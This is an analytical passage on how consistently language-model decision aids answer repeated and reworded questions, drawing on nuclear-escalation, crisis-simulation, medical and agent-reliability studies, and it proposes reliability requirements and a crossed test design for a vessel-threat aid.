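The largest test concerns nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put 151 scenarios to eight language models. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at the AI company Scale AI. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, which draw on scholarship and on records of past crises without describing any particular one. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state has to decide how far to escalate a conflict, and the model recommends one of five options:

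- no escalation
- a threat of conventional force
- the use of conventional force
- a threat of nuclear force
- the use of nuclear force

The other 75 scenarios cover arms control (whether to cooperate with an agreement), non-proliferation (how strongly to intervene against another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (whether to pursue nuclear weapons). Jensen and colleagues placed different countries in the scenarios and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times at a temperature of 1, giving 380,560 responses.

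The first three columns of figures show the share of prompts on which all five runs gave the same answer. The last column shows the share of escalation prompts on which some but not all runs recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

| Model | Escalation | Arms control | Non-proliferation | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers to one escalation prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 86% | 67% | 13% |
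| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 48% | 66% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 75% | 72% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 63% | 66% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 63% | 64% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 49% | 63% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 77% | 55% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 57% | 48% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 65% | 63% | 24% |

On proliferation, by contrast, all five runs agreed on at least 97% of prompts for every model.

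All five runs agreed on 43% of escalation prompts, but an operator who asked twice would see matching answers more often than that, because a single differing run breaks five-way agreement. When four runs agree and one differs, six of the ten possible pairs still match. At least four runs agreed on 67% of escalation prompts, and at least three agreed on 85% or more. These figures imply that two runs picked at random would match between 63% and 71% of the time. Two officers who each asked once, in the same words, would therefore get different recommendations about one time in three.

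Some of these differences are minor. On 53% of escalation prompts, all five runs stayed within one of three tiers: no escalation, conventional force or nuclear force. This includes the 43% with identical answers. On the other 10%, the runs differed only over whether to threaten force or use it. But on 11% of prompts, one model's five runs included both a recommendation not to escalate and one to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

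An average rate can hide how often a model's answers change from run to run. DeepSeek recommended a nuclear threat in 20% of its escalation answers, but 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts that also drew a non-nuclear answer in another run. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

### Changes of country and framing

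Jensen and colleagues also changed the prompts, varying which state received the advice in otherwise identical scenarios. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States.

The added sentences had smaller effects. Telling the model that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. It had no statistically significant effect on the other five models. Mentioning a tactical strike instead had a significant effect only on DeepSeek, whose rate rose by 5.4 points. As with the Brittlebench averages, many individual answers can reverse while the overall rate changes little.

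All of these changes alter the situation, not just the wording. A threat to the state's survival is a new fact, like the engine failure in the earlier vessel example, and a competent adviser might well respond to it. Advice could also reasonably differ between countries. Pakistan's nuclear posture, for instance, threatens early use to deter a conventional attack, while China has a policy of not using nuclear weapons first. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the models' responses for China referred to that policy. The benchmark therefore measures how much answers vary between runs and how they change with the situation, but not whether they change between equivalent wordings.

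### Limits of the benchmark

Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options before every run, so the agreement figures combine the effects of sampling and option order. Order seems to have mattered little on escalation, where each position received between 16.5% and 22.7% of answers, close to the 20% expected if position had no influence. It mattered more on arms control, at least for Llama, which chose the option listed second 65% of the time. Because the order was random, this 65 to 35 split means that position alone determined at least three in ten of Llama's answers. Always listing the options in the same order would remove the variation from shuffling but not the bias toward one position.

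The fixed options may have added to the disagreement. When the researchers offered "None of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Without that option, a model that leans toward conditional cooperation has to choose yes or no, and its choice could differ between runs. On escalation, models chose "None of the above" in only 12 of 64 responses, so the five options seem to fit that task better.

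The scenarios have no correct answers, so nobody can convert the agreement figures into reliability figures. The test also used general-purpose models at a temperature of 1. Agreement would probably be higher at a lower temperature, and a deployed aid with its own instructions and documents could behave differently. The benchmark does show that one run per question is too few to describe how a model answers questions like these.

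### Advice in free text

Many decision aids would give their advice in sentences, which makes disagreement harder to count than it is with fixed options. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tested advice of this kind in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They asked five models to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. They ran 20 simulations for each model. In each simulation, they collected 20 responses to the same prompt at a temperature of 1 and compared all 190 possible pairs.

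To compare two responses they used BERTScore, a measure of similarity. It relies on a language model that represents each word as a list of numbers reflecting its meaning in context, and it matches every word in one text with the closest word in the other. Shrivastava and colleagues subtracted the score from 1 and averaged over pairs:

inconsistency = average of (1 − BERTScore)

Identical texts have an inconsistency score of 0 and unrelated texts about 1. To interpret the values in between, the researchers had a language model alter answers to general-knowledge questions. Swapping in synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form as similar as possible gave 0.37. They therefore treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign that two texts differed at least somewhat in meaning.

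All five models exceeded that level in the crisis simulation. The four OpenAI models became less inconsistent as the temperature was lowered, but they still exceeded it at a temperature of 0.2. Responses varied less when the prompt went on to describe an incident in which a US ship had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the incident narrowed the range of reasonable advice.

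The researchers then wrote 20 equivalent versions of the original prompt and collected one answer to each from the OpenAI models at temperature zero, so that sampling played no part. The answers still differed in meaning by their measure. For every model, rewording at temperature zero caused clearly less inconsistency than sampling at a temperature of 1. It caused about as much as sampling at 0.2, except for GPT-4, where it caused less. The abstract's claim that equivalent wordings can cause more inconsistency than sampling is therefore broader than the detailed results support.

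Larger changes had larger effects. When the researchers also varied the crisis, the model's role and the country it advised, one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was clearly more inconsistent than when it was sampled at a temperature of 1. But a different crisis is a different case, so this result is little evidence about the effect of wording. The amount of variation that equivalent wordings still caused at temperature zero is more useful to someone building an aid.

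### Different text and different decisions

Two responses can receive a high inconsistency score even when most of their advice is compatible. Shrivastava and colleagues print a pair of GPT-4 responses that scored 0.73, far above the study's cut-off. Both recommend going to the United Nations and opening direct talks with the other side. One also recommends that the president withdraw a damaged destroyer for repairs and send no more troops for now, while the other recommends $200 million for automated ship defences and permission to use flares and other non-lethal means.

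Two responses that contradict each other can score much lower, even though a missing "not" would matter far more to an operator than flares. Texts whose meaning the researchers had deliberately changed averaged only 0.37, because most of the words still matched.

The score is still informative, because an operator who asks once sees one list of measures and may never consider those that appeared only in another run. But measuring how often decisions change requires extracting the decision from each response and comparing the decisions directly. Fixed options make the decision explicit in each response, but they leave out answers such as conditional cooperation.

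### Reworded medical questions

Changed answers can also do harm in medical advice. Alkaeed (2026), in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, took 100 medical exam questions, replaced terms with synonyms or restructured the sentences, and gave them to GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three models adapted for medicine. Reordering the sentences lowered the similarity between GPT-3.5's responses and the reference answers from 92.1 to 87.2 out of 100. In one example, restructuring the description of a 72-year-old smoker changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs.

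This is weak evidence about how often rewording changes a diagnosis, because Alkaeed does not report that rate. The 94–95% accuracy given for restructured questions appears to be the share of responses that were valid, not the share that were correct. Some of the rewordings may also not have been equivalent. For example, one listed substitution replaces "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope". The models are also old.

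### Evidence of stable answers

Other results show much more consistency. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) gave 13 "decision models" the same 1,273 exam questions three times. The models gave the same answer in all three runs on 92.3% to 100% of the questions, and four never changed an answer.

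Decision models take a question with a fixed list of options and return a choice with a probability for each option, rather than writing out an answer as the chatbots discussed so far do. Freyer and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on the same questions, but ran each only once, so the figures don't show how consistent those models are. They did not test whether rewording the questions changed the answers.

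The difference in the number of runs also makes this result look further from the nuclear benchmark than it is. If a model gives its preferred answer 90% of the time and the same alternative otherwise, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but five runs only 59%. Still, this accounts for only part of the gap between 43% and 92%.

Consistent answers were sometimes wrong here too. GPT-6 Luna Decisions, the most accurate of the 13, gave the same wrong answer three times to 137 questions, about 11% of the total. A model can also choose the same answer each time but give it a different probability. Freyer and colleagues give the example of a clinic that accepts answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and sends the rest to a doctor. If the same answer gets 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in the next, the clinic would send it to a doctor the first time and accept it the second.

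In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) found stable behaviour in tasks that involve more judgment. Six models steered a simulated drone through wind and obstacles, assigned patients a level of urgency, and divided money among investments. They also rated the risk in each situation from 0 to 100. The researchers ran each condition 30 times and looked at runs in which a model had rated the risk similarly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision in 99% or 100% of those runs in every task. Grok 4 did so in 97% of runs for investments, 78% for the drone and 66% for patients.

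These figures leave out changes in the ratings themselves. Qwen3-Max made the same kind of drone decision in 100% of runs with similar ratings, but its ratings of identical conditions had a standard deviation equal to 52% of their mean. Decisions that follow consistently from ratings do not help an operator much if the aid rates the same flight safe in the morning and dangerous in the afternoon. Stable risk attitudes help predict which models will tend to be cautious, but they do not ensure that a particular case gets the same answer twice.

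### Why some tasks give steadier answers

Limiting a model to a fixed list of options does not by itself make its answers stable. In the nuclear benchmark, eight models chose between two options on both arms control and proliferation prompts. All five runs agreed on 65% of the arms control prompts and 99% of the proliferation prompts. The proliferation answers were more stable because at least 99% of each model's responses rejected nuclear weapons, while the arms control responses were divided between the two options.

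In a more controlled comparison, *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 285 prompts in which a person or animal is at little risk while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a Labrador is standing in five centimetres of clean water when an e-book reader falls in beside it, and the model has to say which it would deal with first. The facts favour dealing with the e-book reader first, but a general rule about protecting living things favours the dog. Nine models answered each prompt four times. The share of prompts on which a model never changed its choice ranged from 25% for MiniMax M3 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

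The researchers also wrote control prompts in which the rule and the facts did not conflict. In some they replaced the animal with a sturdy object, and in others they put the animal in real danger. Qwen3.5-27B, which had kept to one side on only 31% of the original prompts, did so on 100% of the object prompts and 90% of the danger prompts. Across all nine models, the figures for the controls ranged from 60% to 100%. With only ten prompts of each kind, these percentages are rough, but most of the models were far steadier without the conflict.

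A further experiment by Li and colleagues suggests how the conflict produces reversals. They inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning just before the decision. A sentence saying that living things take priority over property raised the share of answers favouring the person or animal by 19 to 38 percentage points. A sentence restating the physical risks lowered it by at most about 5 points. If sampling determines whether a model writes such a priority rule in a given run, it may also determine the decision.

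Changing only the words had less effect. When the researchers paraphrased what two models had said about the risks earlier in the conversation, the share of answers choosing the object fell from 39.8% to 38.8% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 97.1% to 91.4% for dots3-note-prev. This is limited evidence that answers are stable under rewording, because the researchers did not paraphrase the question itself.

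All of this fits the earlier account of near-ties if conflicting considerations bring the leading answers close together. But calling a case a near-tie just because its answers varied would be circular, so a test should identify such cases in advance. One way would be to ask experts which cases they find difficult and then check whether the model's answers vary most on those.

Overall agreement therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases in a test. Suppose 90 of 100 test cases are as clear as the proliferation prompts, with 99% agreement, and ten are like the escalation prompts, with 43%. Overall agreement would be 93%, but an operator who consults the aid mainly about difficult cases would see agreement much closer to 43%.

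### The comparison with human experts

Human experts are surely inconsistent to some degree too, and an aid should not have to meet a standard that no adviser meets. But none of the studies above asked the same expert to judge the same case twice, so they provide no human figure to compare with the 43%. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers at all, explaining that experts can disagree starkly, so a useful baseline would need responses from a wide range of people.

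The human data in the other studies measure how much people agree with one another, not whether the same person would give the same answer again. Li and colleagues had four people judge each prompt once, and all of them chose the object every time. The way the researchers selected the prompts made this agreement likely. They kept only scenes in which at least four of five reviewers agreed that the object faced the greater harm, and they also considered which side the reviewers would deal with first. Sun and colleagues compared six models with 100 people, who ranged from very cautious to very aggressive. The models covered a narrower range, but each of those people might have been perfectly consistent.

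The right human comparison depends on whom the aid would replace. If it would replace one experienced adviser, its consistency should be compared with how often that adviser gives the same answer to the same case after enough time to forget the first answer. If it would replace whoever is on duty, it should be compared with how often two officers agree, and the aid's figure should then include the different wordings that different operators would use. In both comparisons, the experts should see the same cases and options as the aid, and the number of judgments should match. An expert who answers each escalation scenario twice should be compared with the 63% to 71% agreement between pairs of runs, not with the 43%, which comes from five runs.

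If the experts were no more consistent, the aid's inconsistency would be no reason to prefer them, but it would still be a problem for anyone relying on a single reliability figure. A human adviser who changes an assessment can usually remember the earlier one and say what changed, whereas a language model that starts a new conversation has no record of its earlier answer unless the software supplies one. The operator may therefore never learn that the aid had previously recommended the opposite.

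## Writing a reliability requirement for a language-model aid

An operator cannot see how often an aid would have answered differently, so the reliability requirement has to limit this. The requirement is the written statement of what an aid must achieve before a buyer accepts it. "80% reliable" might be enough for an alarm with a fixed rule, provided the buyer also says which occasions count, but it leaves out most of what an operator needs to know about a language-model aid.

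### Three aids that are all 80% reliable

Suppose three aids answer yes-or-no questions about the same 100 cases. Aids A and B work like the two 80% aids compared earlier, and Aid C falls between them:

- Aid A is right every time on 80 cases and wrong every time on the other 20.
- Aid B has an 80% chance of being right on every case, independently at each run.
- Aid C is right every time on 60 cases, wrong every time on 10, and has a two-in-three chance of being right on each of the remaining 30.

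All three average 80%. For Aid C, that is 60 cases plus two-thirds of 30. To see how they differ, take a case on which an aid has a probability p of being right. Two runs differ if one is right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 2p(1 − p). The chance that five runs are all right is p⁵. A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the aid is always right or always wrong and 0 if it is right half the time. Averaging each measure over the 100 cases gives:

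| | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correctness | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that two runs on a case differ | 0% | 32% | 13% |
| Cases right in all five runs | 80% | 33% | 64% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 | 0.73 |

A test that asks each question only once cannot distinguish these aids. Aid A would score exactly 80, while Aid B would usually score between 76 and 84 and Aid C between 77 and 83. A second run would show the difference, because about 32 of Aid B's answers would change and none of Aid A's would.

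Aid A is the one an operator could learn to use, because it fails on the same 20 cases each time and its developers can look for something those cases have in common. If all 20 are fishing vessels, the developers can use the manual to tell the watch officer to ignore the aid on fishing vessels. But if the cases have nothing in common that the officer can recognize beforehand, Aid A's errors are as hard to foresee as Aid B's.

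Aid A's wrong answers are also harder to catch by asking again, because it repeats them and an officer may take the repetition as confirmation. With Aid B, two matching answers are right 94% of the time (0.64 / 0.68), and if two answers conflict, the officer knows that one is wrong. For the same reason, a vote over several runs can improve Aid B but not Aid A.

Consistency is valuable only alongside correctness, because an aid that was wrong on every case, every time, would still have a perfect outcome consistency of 1.

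### Repeated runs on real tasks

Singh and Vempati also found steady averages alongside changing results when they tested whether language models can operate particle-physics software. In *HEPTOOLBENCH 1.2* (2026), they gave models 28 tasks, such as writing the settings for a simulated collision. A program scored each response from 0 to 1 for partial correctness and separately marked it as a pass only if every critical detail was right.

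To measure run-to-run variability, they ran all the tasks five times on each of ten models. Average scores hardly changed; the typical standard deviation between runs was 0.0126, and no model's number of passes varied by more than three. But 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task, or 17.5%, changed between pass and fail at least once. By the same measure, about 26% of cases would change over five runs of Aid C and 67% over five runs of Aid B.

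Each task had a single wording, so the 17.5% does not include any effect of rewording. The ten models ran on a local computer at mostly default settings, so commercial services could give different results.

Singh and Vempati also report that a small model failed one request in all 100 attempts. By the strictest count, 58 of its responses contained a physics error, while the rest had only syntax or format errors. The scoring may have contributed to the unbroken run of failures, because at that stage it required a folder name that the request had never mentioned. Still, the example shows that a measure based on whether answers are right or wrong can stay at 1 while the answers change.

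### The Princeton reliability measures

The most developed set of measures comes from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The researchers, who work at Princeton University, studied agents: language models that carry out tasks themselves, for example by searching the web or changing a booking. They looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries assess their systems, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

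- **Consistency:** whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions.
- **Robustness:** whether it still succeeds when users reword instructions, tools fail or data arrive in a different format.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail.
- **Safety:** how often it breaks rules, and how much harm results when it does.

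They defined twelve measures across these dimensions. Two of them bear directly on a decision aid. The first is the outcome consistency used above, which they estimate from repeated runs:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

With five runs, a task can score only 1 (all runs alike), 0.36 (one run different) or 0.04 (a three-to-two split). Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund request in three of five attempts and denies the same request in the other two. This task would score 0.04.

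Estimates from a few runs tend to be too high, because a small sample is often more lopsided than the underlying probability. Five runs of Aid B would give an average of about 0.49 instead of the true 0.36, and five runs of Aid C about 0.79 instead of 0.73. The share of pairs of runs that differ does not have this bias. For Aid B, the expected share is 32% however many runs the tester makes. A requirement is therefore easier to enforce if it limits the share of differing pairs.

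The other measure compares accuracy before and after rewording:

prompt robustness = accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with original instructions

The researchers cap the ratio at 1. If an aid is right 80% of the time with the original wording and 72% with new wordings, its prompt robustness is 0.9. Like the averages in Brittlebench, this measure can miss reversals, because answers that become right offset answers that become wrong. It also averages over all the new wordings, so several good ones can hide a very bad one.

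### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks: GAIA, with 165 questions that may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the provider offered that setting. They also had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five ways, imitating hurried users with abbreviations, typos and sentence fragments.

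Over those two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more between runs. Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions than on easier ones, probably because they failed the hard ones every time.

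The effect of rewording depended on the task. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense. Several lost much more on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead to a different web search and errors that compound from there. Simulated technical faults had little effect on most models, so robustness to faults is weak evidence of robustness to wording.

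Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they would fail. If Aid A reported 80% confidence on every case, its confidence would equal its average correctness, but operators could not use it to tell which 20 cases the aid gets wrong.

These results do not transfer directly to an aid that gives one assessment. An agent takes many steps, and two runs can diverge at any of them. On GAIA, the web pages it reads can also change between runs. An aid that gives a short answer would probably be more consistent. However, most of the models without a reasoning mode ran at temperature zero, which Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge may make reliability look better than it would at a higher setting.

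### Objections to measuring consistency separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that measuring accuracy alone is enough only when a model is perfectly accurate, and that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The three aids support this, since they have the same accuracy but very different consistency. Still, the objection that sufficiently capable models will also be reliable becomes stronger as accuracy rises. Two runs of a yes-or-no aid that is 80% correct can differ on 0% to 32% of cases, but at 99% correct they can differ on at most 2%. A buyer of a very accurate aid for clear-cut questions could reasonably worry less about run-to-run variability. This reasoning does not apply to judgments such as those in the escalation scenarios, where nobody can measure accuracy.

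Consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. Rabanser and colleagues agree, and say that users can weight the measures for their own purpose or leave some out. A decision aid may have some tasks that call for variety and others that call for consistency. An officer who asks for possible explanations of a vessel's behaviour may benefit from variety, but if the officer asks whether the vessel is a threat, a second run should not reverse the answer.

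Rabanser and colleagues' argument about human review is less convincing for decision aids. They write that an agent needs less reliability when a person checks its output before anything happens, because an inconsistent suggestion is then merely annoying. That may be true for a programmer, who can run the suggested code and see whether it works. The watch officer has no such check, usually sees one answer, and may learn the truth only when it is too late. The officer may also rely on the aid even when ignoring it would be better, as people did in the automation experiments.

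### What official guidance says

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy and procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. Both apply to AI in general, from image recognition to autonomous vehicles.

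The department recognizes that results can change from run to run and with small changes in input. Slides about the guidebook from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre, state that AI is difficult to test partly because even undetectable changes in inputs can alter outputs and many models' outputs are "rarely repeatable". They also state that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. The Pentagon's chief AI office, the CDAO, describes its test frameworks as a first step, with more detailed guidebooks to follow.

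The requirement for a particular aid has to state how many runs the supplier must make, how many wordings to try and how many reversals are too many, because a general warning of this kind does not set those numbers. A buyer for British or NATO forces will need to check those forces' test rules first.

Civilian guidance in the United States is also developing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on benchmark tests of language models. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft discusses sensitivity to prompts and lists the number of trials per question as a setting, mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The commenters, who draw on the same Princeton research, want repeated runs to be a basic part of any test protocol. They also ask for systematic rewording of prompts and reports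 of worst-case outcomes alongside averages.

### An example requirement

Classical reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet fit agents, because people cannot list every situation an agent will meet or agree on everything that counts as a failure. A decision aid has a narrower job, so its buyer can come much closer to doing both. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the conditions under which it holds, and documented evidence.

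The table applies this to an aid that answers "threat", "no threat" or "cannot tell" when a watch officer asks about a vessel. The numbers are invented, and a real buyer would set them according to the consequences of a wrong answer.

| Clause | Example |
|---|---|
| Cases | Reports on unidentified vessels, in the mix expected on patrol, with separate results for cases that experts find difficult |
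| Wordings | Questions that watch officers type freely, including abbreviations and typing errors |
| Settings and version | A named model version with fixed temperature, instructions, documents and answer format, and a new conversation for each question |
| Average correctness | At least 80% over all cases, wordings and runs |
| Worst permitted wording | At least 75% for every officer's own way of asking |
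| Changed answers | At most 10% between two runs of the same input, and at most 15% between two equivalent wordings |
| Severity | At most 3% of answers about genuine threats are "no threat" |
| Declined cases | At most 10% of answers are "cannot tell" |
| Cases without a correct answer | Separate limits, and no contribution to average correctness |

Of the three invented aids, only Aid A would stay within the limit on answers that change between runs. Aid C would exceed it slightly, at 13%, and Aid B would exceed it by a wide margin.

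### Cases, wordings and settings

The buyer has to define the population of cases. Otherwise, a supplier could meet almost any overall figure by adding enough obviously harmless vessels. Experts should identify the difficult cases in advance, and those cases need separate results.

Saying who will word the questions is just as important. If officers choose from a menu of five questions, those five are the only wordings to test. If officers type freely, the test needs wordings from people like them. One way to collect these is to show several officers the same case and have each write the question they would ask. Paraphrases from a language model are cheaper, but they depend on how the researchers instruct it. GPT-4o wrote tidy versions for Brittlebench but imitated careless typing in the Princeton tests. Even in the Princeton tests, it was told to preserve every piece of information, whereas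 a real officer may leave something out. The requirement should therefore say which facts reach the aid automatically and which the officer has to type.

The settings should cover everything that can change the prompt or the way the model answers it, including the form of the answer. In HEPToolBench, Singh and Vempati gave 42 deployments (models running on a particular service or computer) the same five requests in two versions. The models passed 21 of 210 attempts when they had to write commands in the physics software's own syntax, and 159 when they filled in named fields and an ordinary program wrote the commands. Part of the gap came from more lenient scoring of the fields, but when the researchers applied equally lenient rules to both versions for a subset of 17 deployments, the models still passed only 11 of 85 attempts with commands, compared with 72 with fields. A reliability figure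 for one answer format may therefore be a poor guide to reliability in another.

Every part of the requirement has to refer to a named version of the aid. Pan and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system is valid only while its conditions remain materially unchanged. The requirement should say that if the model, the instructions or the document collection changes, the reliability figure is no longer valid until someone has retested whatever the change could affect.

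### Correctness and changed answers

Average correctness is still worth requiring, because an aid that is consistent but usually wrong is useless. Measuring it requires a trustworthy answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On the verified tasks, the models' accuracy was higher, and their confidence matched their success much better. A faulty key makes a correct, confident agent look wrong and overconfident. The requirement should specify who decides the correct answers, and testers should check that each question asks for everything the scoring requires.

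A minimum score for the worst wording protects operators whose phrasing gets much worse answers than the average suggests, possibly below the 70% threshold. If officers can type anything, no test can find the worst possible wording, so the minimum has to apply to something testable, such as each officer's own questions or each style of asking. The lowest of several measured scores will also be low partly by chance, and the test has to allow for that.

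The accuracy floor does not limit how many answers change with rewording. An aid could be right 80% of the time with each of two wordings but make its mistakes on different cases. If none of the errors overlapped, rewording would change 40% of the answers, yet both wordings would pass a floor of 75%. A requirement can rule this out by also limiting the share of answers that change.

That limit has to be low enough that some aids could fail it. Two runs of a yes-or-no aid that is 80% correct differ on at most 32% of cases on average, so every such aid would meet a limit of 35%. For an aid that is 90% correct, the maximum is 18%. The limit should also apply to pairs of answers, because a requirement that all runs agree becomes harder to meet with every run the tester adds. It should count every change in the answer itself, including a switch from one mistake to another.

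Some buyers may prefer to specify the share of cases that the aid gets right in all of, say, five runs. This measure, which Pan and colleagues recommend reporting, combines correctness and consistency in one number. But a buyer cannot tell from a low figure which of the two is the problem. An aid that is always right on a third of cases and always wrong on the rest would score 33%, the same as Aid B.

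### Severity and declined answers

Some errors do more harm than others. Calling a fishing boat a threat may waste an hour, while calling an attacker harmless may get people killed. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. The Princeton measure of safety does this with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Four low-severity errors then count the same as one high-severity error, and few operators would accept that weighting. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare catastrophes. For the same reason, a requirement should set a separate limit on the worst kind of error, as the example does for missed threats.

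Some changes in an answer are also more serious than others. A buyer might tolerate some switching between neighbouring options but set a far lower limit for extreme reversals, such as those between no escalation and nuclear weapons in the nuclear benchmark.

Pan and colleagues argue that a system should get credit for declining to answer or passing a case to a person when it lacks support for a conclusion. This is sensible, but it can distort the reliability figure. Suppose an aid declines 40 of 100 cases and is right on 57 of the other 60. Its reliability is 95% on the cases it answers, 57% on all cases, and 97% if every declined case counts as a success. The requirement should specify which figure it uses and limit how often the aid may decline, because an aid that declined every case could score 100% by the last measure. An aid that answers a case in one run and declines it in the next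 should count as having changed its answer.

### Cases without a correct answer

Experts disagree on some questions, such as whether to escalate a crisis, and no later event will show who was right. A buyer can still set several requirements for the aid in these cases.

The limits on changed answers need no answer key, so they can apply in full. Experts can also define a range of acceptable answers. For example, ten experts might judge each option, and an answer would fail if fewer than two would defend it. This rules out extreme advice without requiring a single right choice. The test should also include some pairs of cases in which a new fact ought to change the advice.

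Testers can check parts of a written answer even when they cannot judge its conclusion. They can see whether it uses the facts in the report, invents any others, and mentions the evidence against its recommendation. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to programming assistants, whose work often has no simple pass or fail, in *AgentLens*. They combine automatic checks with written reviews by language models, which score the final result, compliance with instructions and other qualities separately and cite evidence for each score. The researchers have not yet completed a formal study of whether these reviews agree with human judgment, so a buyer who adopted the method for a threat assessment would need experts to check a sample of the reviews.

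Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and when there is no answer key, a check of the aid's reasoning may be the best evidence available. But they also warn that a model can produce a fluent explanation after the fact. A sound explanation gives the officer something to verify, but it does not prove the model reached its answer that way.

Results on cases with no correct answer should stay separate from average correctness, whatever the buyer requires for those cases. Suppose 40 of 100 test cases have no correct answer. The aid gives an acceptable response to all 40 and gets 40 of the other 60 right. A supplier who combined the two results could report 80%, although the aid was right on only 67% of the cases that have a correct answer.

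## Testing across cases, wordings and runs

A buyer who sets limits like these needs to test whether an aid meets them. Testing 200 cases once each, in one wording, shows how often the aid was right that time, but not how many answers would change with another wording or another run. To find that out, testers have to run every case in every wording more than once, which statisticians call a crossed design. With 200 vessel reports, five wordings and three runs of each combination, this produces 3,000 answers.

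### Choosing the cases

Test cases should be a random sample of the work the aid will do, such as last year's reports of unidentified vessels, rather than cases chosen because they seem interesting. Unpublished cases are safer because the model may have seen published ones in training.

A random sample may contain too few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of reports concern genuine threats, a sample of 200 will include about four, far too few to check whether the aid meets a limit of calling at most 3% of genuine threats harmless. Even if the aid missed none of 100 genuine threats, the testers could only just rule out a miss rate above 3% at 95% confidence. They should therefore add genuine threats to the sample and give each threat less weight when they calculate the average.

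The cases that are difficult for the aid may differ from those that experts mark as difficult. In a report for NIST, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 22 language models on three benchmarks. One was GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions that their writers had labelled by difficulty. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, these labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers should therefore look for unstable answers among the cases labelled easy too.

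### Collecting the wordings

In a crossed test, each wording has to fit every case. This is simple if the aid receives the report automatically, because one officer's question, such as "Does this vessel pose a threat to the exercise?", can follow any report. If officers have to type the facts themselves, each of the five has to write a question for each of the 200 cases, and a "wording" means one officer's way of asking. The testers should leave in abbreviations and typing errors, since they are part of how that officer asks.

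Testers who have no access to operators can use rules to construct wordings. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) describes one method that replaces words with controlled synonyms and rearranges sentences according to their grammar, so that the new version is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. These wordings are probably equivalent, but they are unlikely to resemble what a tired officer types.

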